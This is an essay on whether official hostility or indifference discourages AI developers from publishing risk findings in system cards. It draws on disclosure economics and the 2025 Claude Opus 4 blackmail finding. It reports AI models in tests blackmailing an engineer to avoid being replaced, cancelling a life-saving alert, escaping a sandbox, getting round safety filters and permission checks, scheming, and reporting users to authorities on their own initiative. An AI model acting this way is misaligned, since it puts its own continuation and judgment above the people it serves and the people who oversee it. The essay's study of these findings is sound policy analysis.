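# Do Hostile or Indifferent Official Reactions Discourage AI Developers from Disclosing Risks?

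## What AI developers publish about risk, and the worry about official reactions

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. When one of them releases a new model, it usually publishes a report, called a system card or model card, on the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. Governments, outside researchers and the public get much of what they know about a model's dangers from these reports, which the companies write about their own products. Since 2025, some US officials have dismissed developers' warnings as fear-mongering, while the government has said little publicly about reports that were late or never published. Critics fear that these two reactions together lead developers to disclose less.

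### What a system card contains

The terms "model card" and "system card" once meant different things. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications and information policy, describes a model card as covering the performance and intended uses of a single model, and a system card as showing how a whole product, often several models working together, carries out a task. Frontier developers now use the terms more or less interchangeably, and the documents have grown. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages. It covers catastrophic risks, hacking ability, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model acts on a computer, alignment, the model's possible welfare, and ordinary capabilities such as coding.

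Two kinds of published content cause most of the worry about official reactions. One is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could help with serious harm, such as making biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. On chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". It also judged, with some stated uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

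A misalignment finding is evidence that a model pursues aims or uses means its developer did not intend. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners caught the model "exploiting a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside its environment". A sandbox is a sealed-off space that software is not supposed to leave. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. While monitoring the model's use inside the company, Anthropic also found that it worked around safety filters or switched off permission checks to finish a user's task in fewer than one in ten thousand monitored responses.

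Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes how the company assessed the models' capabilities. Testers examined several snapshots of each model from different points in training, including "helpful-only" versions without the safety training. They put all the scores into one report, which a second internal team criticised. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the company's risk policy then decided which safeguards each model needed. They could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so they released it under a stricter standard as a precaution. A result of this kind can therefore lead a developer to adopt stricter safeguards before any outsider has read it.

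Outsiders have limited means of checking all this. Anthropic ran most of its 2026 tests in-house, and Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy complained in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* (2025) that the companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". The cards also change after release, so anyone comparing them has to check which version of each they are reading. According to the change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company expanded its alignment section six days after publication to say more about the limits of its tests, warning that an absence of observed failures does not show the model to be reliable in other settings.

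### The promises behind the practice

When the disputes over missing and alarming reports began in spring 2025, no US law required developers to publish system cards. Disclosure was voluntary and based on two sets of promises.

Seven companies made the first set of commitments in July 2023. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments. In the sixth, the companies undertook to publish a report for every significant new public model release, covering their safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. They intended the promise to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into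 force.

The sixth commitment gives companies a lot of discretion. It applies only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time. It covers dangerous-capability results only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". That exception is sensible for results that could serve as instructions for causing harm, but each company decides for itself when it applies. The commitment sets no deadline or penalty. OpenAI relied on the first limit in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying it was not a frontier model. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. Transformer noted that some people argued this broke no promise, because the commitments did not specifically require the card and the model to appear together.

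The second set dates from an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, where, according to the UK government, 16 companies signed, including some from China and the United Arab Emirates. xAI, which had not been among the seven of 2023, also signed. AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains two promises that bear on disclosure. Each company would publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in France, and the framework would set thresholds beyond which a risk would count as intolerable. Each would also be publicly transparent about how it carried the framework out, unless doing so would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The signatories promised to share more detail privately with their home governments where appropriate, which presupposes that those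 governments want to hear it.

### Washington's turn towards opportunity

The Biden administration, which had collected the 2023 promises, left office in January 2025. On his first day President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to report safety-test results to the government, and within the week he signed a new order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. In February Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The Seoul signatories had been due to publish their frameworks by that summit. The Commerce Department dropped the word "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute in June, and the administration's AI Action Plan of July presented AI as a race that America had to win. None of this cancelled the companies' promises, which were written to last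 until regulation replaced them. Not everyone in the administration was indifferent to disclosure. Dean Ball, who became a White House adviser on AI in 2025, had earlier joined the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo in arguing that transparency was the key to making AI go well.

### The worry, in two parts

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in a fictional test scenario, and many alarming headlines followed. A few days later, Goldman (2025) asked in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, "will the inevitable backlash discourage other AI companies from being just as open?" Goldman was thinking of the press and social media. The worry about officials is narrower but stronger, because a government can withhold contracts and permissions as well as approval.

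The worry is that if officials attack developers that publish evidence of risk, and do not react when developers publish late, in little detail or not at all, developers will publish less such evidence than they would have under a different official reaction. This could happen even while the cards get longer every year, because models are growing more capable and there is more to report.

There are two claims in it, and either could hold without the other.

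- **Hostility raises the cost of speaking.** An official who calls a finding fear-mongering may frighten off customers, sour the company's dealings with government, or prepare the ground for something worse than words. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, followed Anthropic over six months that began with a 19,000-word essay of warning and ended with what Stan called a White House shutdown. Whether the warnings had anything to do with the shutdown is a separate matter, but a rival deciding what to publish might not wait to find out.
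- **Silence removes the cost of not speaking.** If a company skips a report and no official remarks on it, the company has saved the effort and the embarrassment and lost nothing.

The second claim assumes that developers once faced consequences for not disclosing, which is doubtful, at least for penalties. The 2023 commitments included no penalties, and even under an administration that wanted disclosure, NTIA found in March 2024 that cards varied widely in breadth and depth. Meta had given a breakdown of the training data for its first LLaMA model but only a vague sentence about the data for the second. Official silence may instead have removed the expectation that someone in government would eventually ask.

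### Three views of what drives disclosure

People who believe that developers are being discouraged from disclosing risks argue that a company that looks for bad behaviour and reports it seems worse than one that never looked. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude 4 You*, quoted David Manheim's comparison to a car company that is the only one to publish how many people its cars have killed or injured. It would look far less safe than its silent competitors, though it would also have the clearest reason to bring the number down. A commenter on *On closed door AI safety research*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, described Anthropic as "being punished" for its openness about Opus 4. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, drew the same lesson from airlines, which found that stating a fear about themselves did them more harm than saying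 nothing. In all three examples, the punishment comes from the public and the press. Official hostility plausibly adds to it, but that claim needs separate evidence.

Sceptics answer that frightening disclosures benefit AI companies by attracting attention and making their products sound powerful, so a scolding from an official deters little and may even help. Serazio (2026) made this argument about extinction warnings in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argued that the AI industry floods the debate with future dangers, whereas tobacco companies in the 1950s sowed doubt about the dangers of their product. A political version of the argument is regulatory capture, in which the warnings serve to bring in rules that burden smaller rivals.

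Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejected all of these stories, arguing that researchers with no ties to the companies are just as concerned and that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies to promote. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) added that developers work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, so an honest warning can easily sound like marketing. These are good replies to a charge of insincerity, but they do less against the sceptics' point about incentives, since a sincere warning can sell a product as well as a cynical one. The sceptics' argument has a different weakness: they mostly discuss speeches and essays about extinction, not system cards. A system card's finding that a model can break into well-defended networks may impress a buyer, but it is harder to see how Anthropic's admission that Mythos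 5.1 is "less honest under pressure" than its recent predecessors would help sell it.

The remaining view is that **disclosure follows competition and law**, and that official tone matters little. On this view, companies withhold what would help a rival or make a product look bad, whoever is in the White House, and publish what the law requires. *On closed door AI safety research* relays an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that former researchers thought the company was wary of releasing work that showed its Gemini models in a poor light. The post attributes most unpublished safety research to more mundane causes, such as the time it takes to write up. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, a 2025 paper, draws on the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries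 to argue that AI firms control how risk information is produced and may have reasons to conceal or distort it. The timing gives this view some support, because the late Gemini card and the missing GPT-4.1 card came before the uproar over Opus 4 and so cannot have been caused by it. The timing does not weaken the claim about silence, because Washington had already made clear by then that its interest lay elsewhere.

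### Telling the views apart

Four questions bring the evidence in any particular case to bear on the dispute:

1. What did the developer disclose or withhold?
2. How did officials react, if they reacted at all?
3. What did that developer and its rivals publish next?
4. What else could explain the change?

The third question does most of the work, because the views predict different things about later publication.

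| View | After officials attack a disclosure | After officials ignore a missing report | When a disclosure law takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure is being chilled | The developer and its watching rivals publish later, in less detail or in softer words, starting with the kind of finding that drew the attack | Gaps spread to companies that used to report on time | Reports recover where the law protects or compels them; candour beyond the legal minimum stays low |
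| Alarm pays | Alarming findings continue or multiply, above all those that make the model look powerful | Companies with something impressive to announce still publish; dull or merely embarrassing results go missing | Little change in the headline warnings |
| Competition and law decide | No consistent change; shifts line up with rushed launches and rivals' releases | Gaps appear when a launch is urgent, whatever officials do | Companies converge on what the law demands |

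Rivals' behaviour is especially informative, because a company under attack may keep publishing out of conviction or stubbornness, or because stopping would look like a confession. A competitor that has never published a comparable finding can decide not to start without anyone noticing. This also makes the discouraging effect hard to observe, since outsiders won't learn of an unwritten report unless an employee talks or a court obtains the company's papers.

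The fourth question becomes harder to answer in 2026. In its September card that year, Anthropic wrote frankly about weapons, dishonesty and evaded safeguards, after months in which officials had accused the company of fear-mongering. This is some evidence that hostility doesn't discourage disclosure. But Anthropic now also does its testing under a compliance framework written for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice, and without those rules, hostility might have led it to disclose less. A better test is whether companies keep publishing material that no rule requires, such as the details of an embarrassing misalignment finding, after officials have attacked them for it.

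## How backlash and indifference change what a company chooses to publish

Economists have asked since around 1980 why a company would publish unflattering facts about itself when no rule requires it. Much of their answer is that buyers will suspect a seller who keeps quiet if they know the seller has the facts and could prove them at no cost. That suspicion can lead sellers to disclose nearly everything. Official hostility gives a company more to lose by publishing, while official indifference weakens the suspicion that silence would otherwise raise.

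### Why silence should give a company away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the argument with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and is not allowed to lie, but he can say as little as he likes. If he says there are at least six, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. If he says nothing, the buyer assumes the box is empty. The seller can foresee this, so he does best by stating the true number.

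Economists call this result unraveling because sellers leave the silent group one after another. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes the version with many firms and credits it to Paul Milgrom's 1981 work. The firm with the best news discloses first to set itself apart. The firms still silent now look worse, so the one with the second-best news discloses too, and so on down to the bottom.

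If Grossman's argument held for AI, a ban on lying would be enough to get system cards published, without a disclosure law or a friendly government, because customers would assume the worst about any model without a card. But OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no card, and Grossman's conditions suggest how a company can do that without customers drawing that conclusion. The seller's claim has to be easy to prove and easy to check, as a diamond's weight is and a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world isn't. Buyers also have to know that the seller has the information, and they have to think through what the seller's silence means.

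### How companies get away with silence

In 1983, Robert Verrecchia dropped the assumption that disclosure is free. In his model, which Smith simplifies in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a firm incurs a fixed cost to disclose, such as the expense of producing and verifying the evidence or the harm from letting competitors see it. Firms with very good news still disclose, but for those with mediocre news it isn't worth the cost. Their silence helps firms with bad news, because investors can no longer assume that a silent firm has the worst news.

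*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises two of Verrecchia's results. When disclosure costs a firm more, news has to be better before the firm will publish it. A firm with more precise information will publish worse news, because withholding it does the firm more damage. Safety tests of AI models are often imprecise. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators usually get limited access to a model and days rather than weeks to test it. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. By Verrecchia's reasoning, a developer loses less by withholding an imprecise result than a precise one.

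Companies may also withhold information when disclosing it has no direct cost. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts that competitors couldn't use. One answer, again in Smith's version, is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. They would value a firm with no news as average, so a manager with bad news gains by staying silent. If quality is spread evenly from worst to best and one firm in five has no information, about 31% of the informed firms will stay silent, even when disclosure is free and investors are fully suspicious of silence.

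This fits misalignment findings better than dangerous-capability results. Outsiders expect a frontier developer to have tested whether its model can help with biological weapons, so leaving out those results invites questions. Few of them know whether a company has staged a scenario to see if its model would deceive or threaten someone. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* found that firms withhold less when investors are more likely to know whether the firm has received information. An official who asked a developer which tests it had run would have a similar effect, even without judging the results.

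The remaining possibility is that the audience draws no conclusion from silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which one player held private information and could choose to reveal it. The informed players revealed good news and hid bad news. How much they hid depended closely on what they thought the other player would assume, which they guessed accurately on average. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. An AI company's audience gets little such feedback, because withheld test results rarely come to light.

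Professional investors make a milder version of the same mistake. Zhou and Zhou (2020) studied companies that gave no earnings guidance in *The Dog that Did Not Bark*. These companies' shares returned 0.41 percentage points less than normal around the next earnings announcement, which suggests that investors had not fully accounted for the lack of guidance beforehand.

### A worked example

A simple mathematical model can include both what a developer loses by disclosing and the audience's inattention. Suppose every developer knows how safe its AI system is on a scale from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, so the average is 0.5. A developer that publishes gets credit for its true safety, *x*, but loses *c* by disclosing, which leaves it with *x* − *c*.

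What a silent developer gets depends on its audience. A share *k* draws no conclusion and values it at the average, 0.5. The rest understand that only developers below some threshold *t* stay silent, so they value a silent developer at the average for that group, which is *t*/2. The threshold is the point where a developer does equally well by publishing and by keeping quiet:

*t* − *c* = *k* × 0.5 + (1 − *k*) × *t*/2

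Doubling both sides gives 2*t* − 2*c* = *k* + *t* − *kt*. Collecting the terms in *t* on the left gives *t*(1 + *k*) = *k* + 2*c*, and so

*t* = (*k* + 2*c*) / (1 + *k*)

Because all safety levels are equally likely, *t* is also the share of developers that stay silent. When *c* and *k* are both zero, *t* is zero and every developer publishes, a result called unraveling. If *c* reaches 0.5, nobody publishes.

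| Share of developers that stay silent | Whole audience suspicious (*k* = 0) | Half draws no conclusion (*k* = 0.5) | Nobody draws a conclusion (*k* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing is free (*c* = 0) | 0% | 33% | 50% |
| Modest cost (*c* = 0.1) | 20% | 47% | 60% |
| Higher cost (*c* = 0.2) | 40% | 60% | 70% |

With a publishing cost of 0.1 and a fully suspicious audience, the least safe 20% of developers stay silent. When half the audience stops drawing conclusions from silence, that figure rises to about 47%, even though the publishing cost is unchanged. The audience as a whole then overestimates the silent group's average safety, putting it at 0.37 when it is actually 0.23.

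The effects of hostility and indifference partly overlap. Compared with a baseline where publishing carries no penalty and silence draws full suspicion, 20% of developers stay quiet because of hostility alone and 33% because of indifference alone. When both are present, 47% stay quiet rather than the combined 53%, since some developers would have kept quiet for either reason.

### What the two numbers stand for

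For an AI developer, *c* includes far more than the work of writing a system card. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) describe the drawbacks of reporting on models that companies use internally. Figures on computing power can reveal a research strategy and push competitors to speed up. Admitting that models work with little human oversight can attract scrutiny from the public or regulators. Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing only summaries and giving the details to trusted outsiders, but concede that a regulator could still find the practices worrying.

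Official hostility raises *c* through lost contracts, harder negotiations and bad publicity. *c* depends on what a developer expects to lose, so an attack on one company can raise it for all developers.

The share *k* is best weighted by importance, because a government that buys a company's products or could restrict its sales matters more than a casual reader. Officials can also change what other people notice. A VoxEU column about such experiments concluded that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". Customers don't get that help when officials say nothing about a missing report.

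Official silence about a published report may encourage disclosure. Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh (2004), in *Disclosure to an Audience with Limited Attention*, modelled an audience that can overlook both what firms publish and what they leave out. Firms disclosed less when the audience overlooked missing disclosures and more when it overlooked published ones, plausibly because a bad result does a company less harm if nobody dwells on it. By this logic, an administration that ignored everything would have mixed effects. Disclosure would suffer most if officials attacked published warnings and overlooked missing ones, which is what critics describe.

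The length of system cards may make disclosure easier too. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, studied a seller some of whose customers don't know that a product might have a harmful effect. The more such customers there are, the less likely the seller is to disclose. It discloses more if it can reach the aware customers without alerting the others. A 200-page technical report does roughly that, because specialists read it and most customers don't. If an official denounces a finding from deep in the report, customers who never read it are likely to hear about it.

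Official indifference does more harm when the audience was previously attentive. With *c* at 0.1, raising *k* from 0 to 0.5 leads another 27% of developers to stay silent, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds only 13%. If nobody in Washington ever drew conclusions from a missing card, even when the White House was collecting promises of transparency, the later indifference had little effect on disclosure.

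### Alarming findings

The example's weakest assumption is that disclosure has a fixed cost. According to Smith, a common criticism of Verrecchia's model is that this cost doesn't depend on the news being disclosed. The criticism applies here because officials don't accuse a developer of fear-mongering for reporting that its model is harmless.

Suppose instead that the penalty for disclosing is 0.2 × (1 − *x*), so it ranges from zero for a perfectly safe model to 0.2 for the least safe. The average over all developers is still 0.1. With a fully suspicious audience, the silent share rises from 20% to 29%, because officials are now harsher on the developers who were already close to staying silent, though no harsher overall. If half the audience is inattentive, the share stays at about 47%, because the borderline developer now has a model of about average safety and faces about the same penalty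 as before.

The cost *c* may also be negative if, as the sceptics argue, an alarming finding advertises a powerful product to customers and that publicity is worth more than the trouble. At −0.1, every company discloses when the audience is suspicious, and only 20% stay silent when half the audience is inattentive. Admissions that a model is dishonest, unlike reports of its hacking skill, have little advertising value to offset official scorn, so they should become rarer or vaguer first if hostility does discourage disclosure.

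A more basic problem is that managers forecast poor results more often than voluntary-disclosure models can explain, as Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma found in work Smith cites. In these models, managers care only about today's share price. Real managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or may fear a lawsuit if they wait. Anthropic's system cards, with their admissions about dishonesty and evaded safeguards, are hard to explain without a motive of this kind. A company that values candour for its own sake, or wants to warn others, benefits from disclosing, and that benefit is subtracted from *c*. Hostility has to outweigh the benefit before it changes what the company publishes.

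### When a rival is listening

A model's power interests competitors as well as customers. With this in mind, *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) applies disclosure theory to AI laboratories. It begins with Anthropic's announcement on April 7, 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing to help defenders fix the flaws. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding notes that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's own plans.

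In the model, a laboratory finds solid evidence that its AI has a dangerous capability and decides whether to warn the public. A warning lets defenders protect themselves. A rival also sees it and decides whether to speed up its own research. The confirmed danger gives the rival a reason for caution, since an accident would hurt both companies. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so the warning also suggests that the rival is falling behind. Laboratories with the best projects lose the most from a faster rival, so they withhold their findings more often.

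Ding's numerical example uses invented values, so only the pattern matters. Advanced laboratories report 18% of their dangerous findings, other laboratories report 28%, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. Ding then lets laboratories report to defenders through a confidential channel that the rival can't observe. Advanced laboratories now report 31% of their findings, publicly or privately, and the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings. Reporting then reduces the risk of an accident by more than six times as much as it did without the channel. The pattern can reverse if one laboratory is too far ahead to catch, because news of its progress then discourages others from trying.

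Officials don't appear in this model, but their hostility can be treated as a cut in any outside reward for warning. A laboratory's total return from warning is that reward plus its own stake in the accidents that defenders prevent. When the rival speeds up only some of the time, the number of warnings is proportional to the total return. But in Ding's illustration, a moderate cut in the outside reward makes accidents slightly less likely, because fewer warnings set off fewer races.

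Indifference does more damage, at least if officials are among the defenders who ought to act. If they respond so weakly that a warning prevents only a third as many accidents, and the outside reward stays the same, then in Ding's formula warnings slightly raise the risk of an accident instead of lowering it. This is because the rival still learns that it is behind, but the warning makes few people safer.

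This analysis leaves out what rivals can read directly in a disclosure. Ding's warning reveals only the danger, but a real system card also contains benchmark scores.

### Having nothing to report

A developer can also avoid publishing bad news by not looking for it. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) modelled firms that can pay to find out how much harm their products will do. When disclosure is voluntary, a firm that gets a bad result stays silent and looks the same as firms that never tested, whereas compulsory disclosure forces it to publish whatever it finds.

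Firms test less when they must disclose the results, because a bad result does more harm if they can't hide it. They also lose less by not testing, because consumers know that a silent firm has no results and no longer suspect it of hiding bad ones.

In the worked example, testing gives a developer the option to publish a good result, whereas an untested developer can only stay silent. If the audience's beliefs stay as they are, that option is worth (1 − *t*)²/2. It is worth 0.50 when the audience is suspicious and there is no penalty for publishing. A penalty of 0.1 reduces it to 0.32, and if half the audience is also inattentive, it falls to 0.14. Hostility and indifference therefore both make testing less worthwhile, even when the developer remains free to hide the result.

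Once disclosure is compulsory, everyone values an untested developer at 0.5. A tested developer can also expect 0.5 on average, but it loses 0.1 by publishing, so testing leaves it worse off. This holds even if the test is free, a case that *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) had already examined. In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, testing keeps some value under compulsory disclosure because a firm that knows its risks can set a better price. Even so, a company has a clear reason not to test if the law compels publication but not testing and officials attack what developers publish. Fear that its own research will be used as evidence in court also discourages a company from testing.

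Economists disagree about how bad it is if firms test less. Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to gather information, and that sellers should have to disclose. Polinsky and Shavell later found that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure could be better for society. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* adds that mandatory disclosure is no longer ideal when owners know more about their assets than buyers do, even before the owners investigate. AI developers are in that position because they watch a model throughout its training, so a developer that suspects a problem knows which test to skip.

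The danger is limited because developers need test results to choose safeguards, as Anthropic did when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help with weapons. Skipping that kind of test would be reckless even for a company that didn't care about its reputation. Tests designed to provoke deception or disobedience are probably easier to drop, since a release is less likely to depend on them.

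Strict liability, which makes a firm pay for any harm its product causes, would remove much of the problem in Polinsky and Shavell's basic model. Customers who are sure of compensation don't need to know the risk, so a bad result doesn't drive them away.

The remaining option is to require the tests themselves. Polinsky and Shavell agree that compulsory disclosure would be best if a government could perfectly control what firms investigate, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do this. They cite American bicycle rules, which require manufacturers to test the brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and don't require them to test how long the brake cables last. Regulators would similarly have to anticipate how an AI might deceive before they could prescribe tests for it.

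## The Claude Opus 4 blackmail finding of May 2025

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card, nearly three times as long as the card for its previous model, according to Simon Willison's Weblog. About 30 of those pages contained the company's first published broad assessment of whether a new model deceived people, hid its goals or resisted control. The public reacted loudly to a few paragraphs of the card and governments hardly reacted, so the case is better evidence about public backlash and official silence than about official hostility.

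### What the card reported

In the blackmail test, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also used the system prompt, a standing instruction that a model receives before a conversation starts, to tell it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

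Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail in 84% of runs when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing its values. Anthropic reported that the rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values, but gave no figure. Earlier Claude models had also tried blackmail, though less often.

The testers had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When it had other options, it strongly preferred milder ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The finding took up three paragraphs of the card. In the card's summary, Anthropic described such extreme actions as "rare and difficult to elicit" in the final model, though more common than in earlier ones. It concluded that its alignment results did not amount to a major new risk.

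Anthropic was more concerned that early versions of Opus 4 obeyed system prompts that asked for plainly harmful behaviour. In simulations, they tried to buy fentanyl, stolen identities and weapons-grade nuclear material. Staff discovered that they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. They restored it and made several other changes, which largely solved the problem. Outsiders would probably never have learned of this mistake if Anthropic had not disclosed it.

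The card also included an assessment by Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo advised against deploying an early version, even inside the company, because it schemed so often. Anthropic thought the obedience problem explained most of this, and believed the final model behaved about as well as others on the market. But it acknowledged that it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model.

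In a separate finding, Opus 4 frequently locked users out of systems or emailed the press and law enforcement when the users did something seriously wrong and it had access to a command line and an instruction such as "take initiative". In one simulation, its system prompt told it to act boldly and follow its conscience. It found evidence that a drug company planned to falsify safety data, and wrote to two federal health authorities, copying in the financial regulator's whistleblower address and the news organisation ProPublica. Anthropic warned that a model with incomplete or misleading information could report innocent people, and advised users to be careful with such instructions.

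Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards for Opus 4 as a precaution, not in response to the blackmail. Anthropic said they included narrow filters for requests about weapons of mass destruction and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Newspaper readers could easily have connected the safeguards with the blackmail, because reports on the blackmail often mentioned the model's new safety level. However, Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) explained that the safety level was largely about weapons.

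### Ridicule and distrust

PC Gamer's headline for *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* included the 84% figure but not the conditions that produced it. Axios mentioned that the model had first tried less drastic steps, but not that the testers had ruled out every alternative. Axios asked Anthropic executives about the findings at the company's developer conference. Jan Leike, who led Anthropic's safety work, replied that behaviour like this showed why such testing was needed.

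The finding about reporting users caused more anger among software developers, who were the model's likely customers. Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, had posted on X that the model would contact the press or regulators if it thought someone was doing something "egregiously immoral". VentureBeat collected the replies. One developer wrote, "Nobody likes a rat." Another called the behaviour illegal and wrote, "i will never give this model access to my computer". A third said the statements from Anthropic's safety staff made people root a little more for OpenAI.

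Bowman deleted the post, explaining that people were taking it out of context and that the behaviour was not possible in normal use. VentureBeat corrected its article, which had called the behaviour a feature. The system card, including the finding, stayed online. The backlash did discourage a researcher's informal remarks in this small way, but it did not affect the company's formal report.

Much of the anger came from a misunderstanding. Dubach's *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out* argued that most critics had missed the conditions needed to produce the behaviour. It also described an experiment in which Willison, the developer behind the weblog, gave various models evidence of fraud and an email tool, and concluded that "they pretty much all will" report it. Anthropic had therefore been blamed for something its competitors' models also did.

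Goldman raised the question of backlash in these circumstances, and thought other companies would probably become less forthcoming. Before the launch, an Anthropic product manager had told her that the company hoped for the opposite, a "race to the top" in which its example would put pressure on its rivals.

### Almost no official response

No minister or government agency in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union appears to have responded publicly to the blackmail finding in the months after its release. Members of Congress mentioned it, and White House officials later criticised the study that followed as part of a wider accusation of fear-mongering.

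The closest thing to an official response came in July 2025, when researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute published *Lessons from a Chimp*, a critique of studies of AI scheming. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) counted Anthropic's blackmail research among the studies whose methods they found weak. Their critique was a scientific paper rather than a statement of policy, and they called for better evidence without asking developers to withhold such findings.

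British officials did discuss the general danger. In an October speech quoted by the House of Lords Library, the head of MI5, the domestic security service, spoke of future AI systems that might evade human control. He said, "Given the risk of hype and scaremongering, I will choose my words carefully." The library's briefing used Anthropic's research as an example of misalignment. In the debate that followed in January 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), a peer called the blackmail test a glimpse of "what losing control looks like" and complained that governments were "miles behind".

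Official silence probably did Anthropic little direct harm, but it meant no official publicly asked OpenAI, Google or xAI whether their models would also attempt blackmail.

### Anthropic tests its rivals

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study that placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies similar to the one in the Claude Opus 4 test. The researchers gave the models harmless business goals, then threatened to replace them or changed the company's direction so that it conflicted with those goals. Some models turned to blackmail, and some leaked secrets to competitors.

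In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%, according to *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025). *When AI Blackmail Goes Viral* (Green) reports that Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed the executive with the original prompt, and did so in only 12% of runs after a small change to the scenario. When the researchers explicitly told Claude not to take harmful actions, its rate fell from 96% to 37%.

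The study included a more extreme scenario than the system card had. The executive was in mortal danger, and the models could cancel the emergency alert that would have saved him. Most of the models cancelled it when they faced both replacement and a conflict with their goal. Anthropic called this set-up "extremely contrived".

Anthropic followed its blackmail report with another that included simulated killing, which it would hardly have done if it had learned to keep quiet. The second study did serve Anthropic's interests, though. It showed that the behaviour was "not a quirk of any particular company's approach", and it took away the advantage that rivals had gained by publishing nothing similar. In David Manheim's car comparison, this was like a carmaker publishing its competitors' casualty figures along with its own. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, responded "Yikes" to the study.

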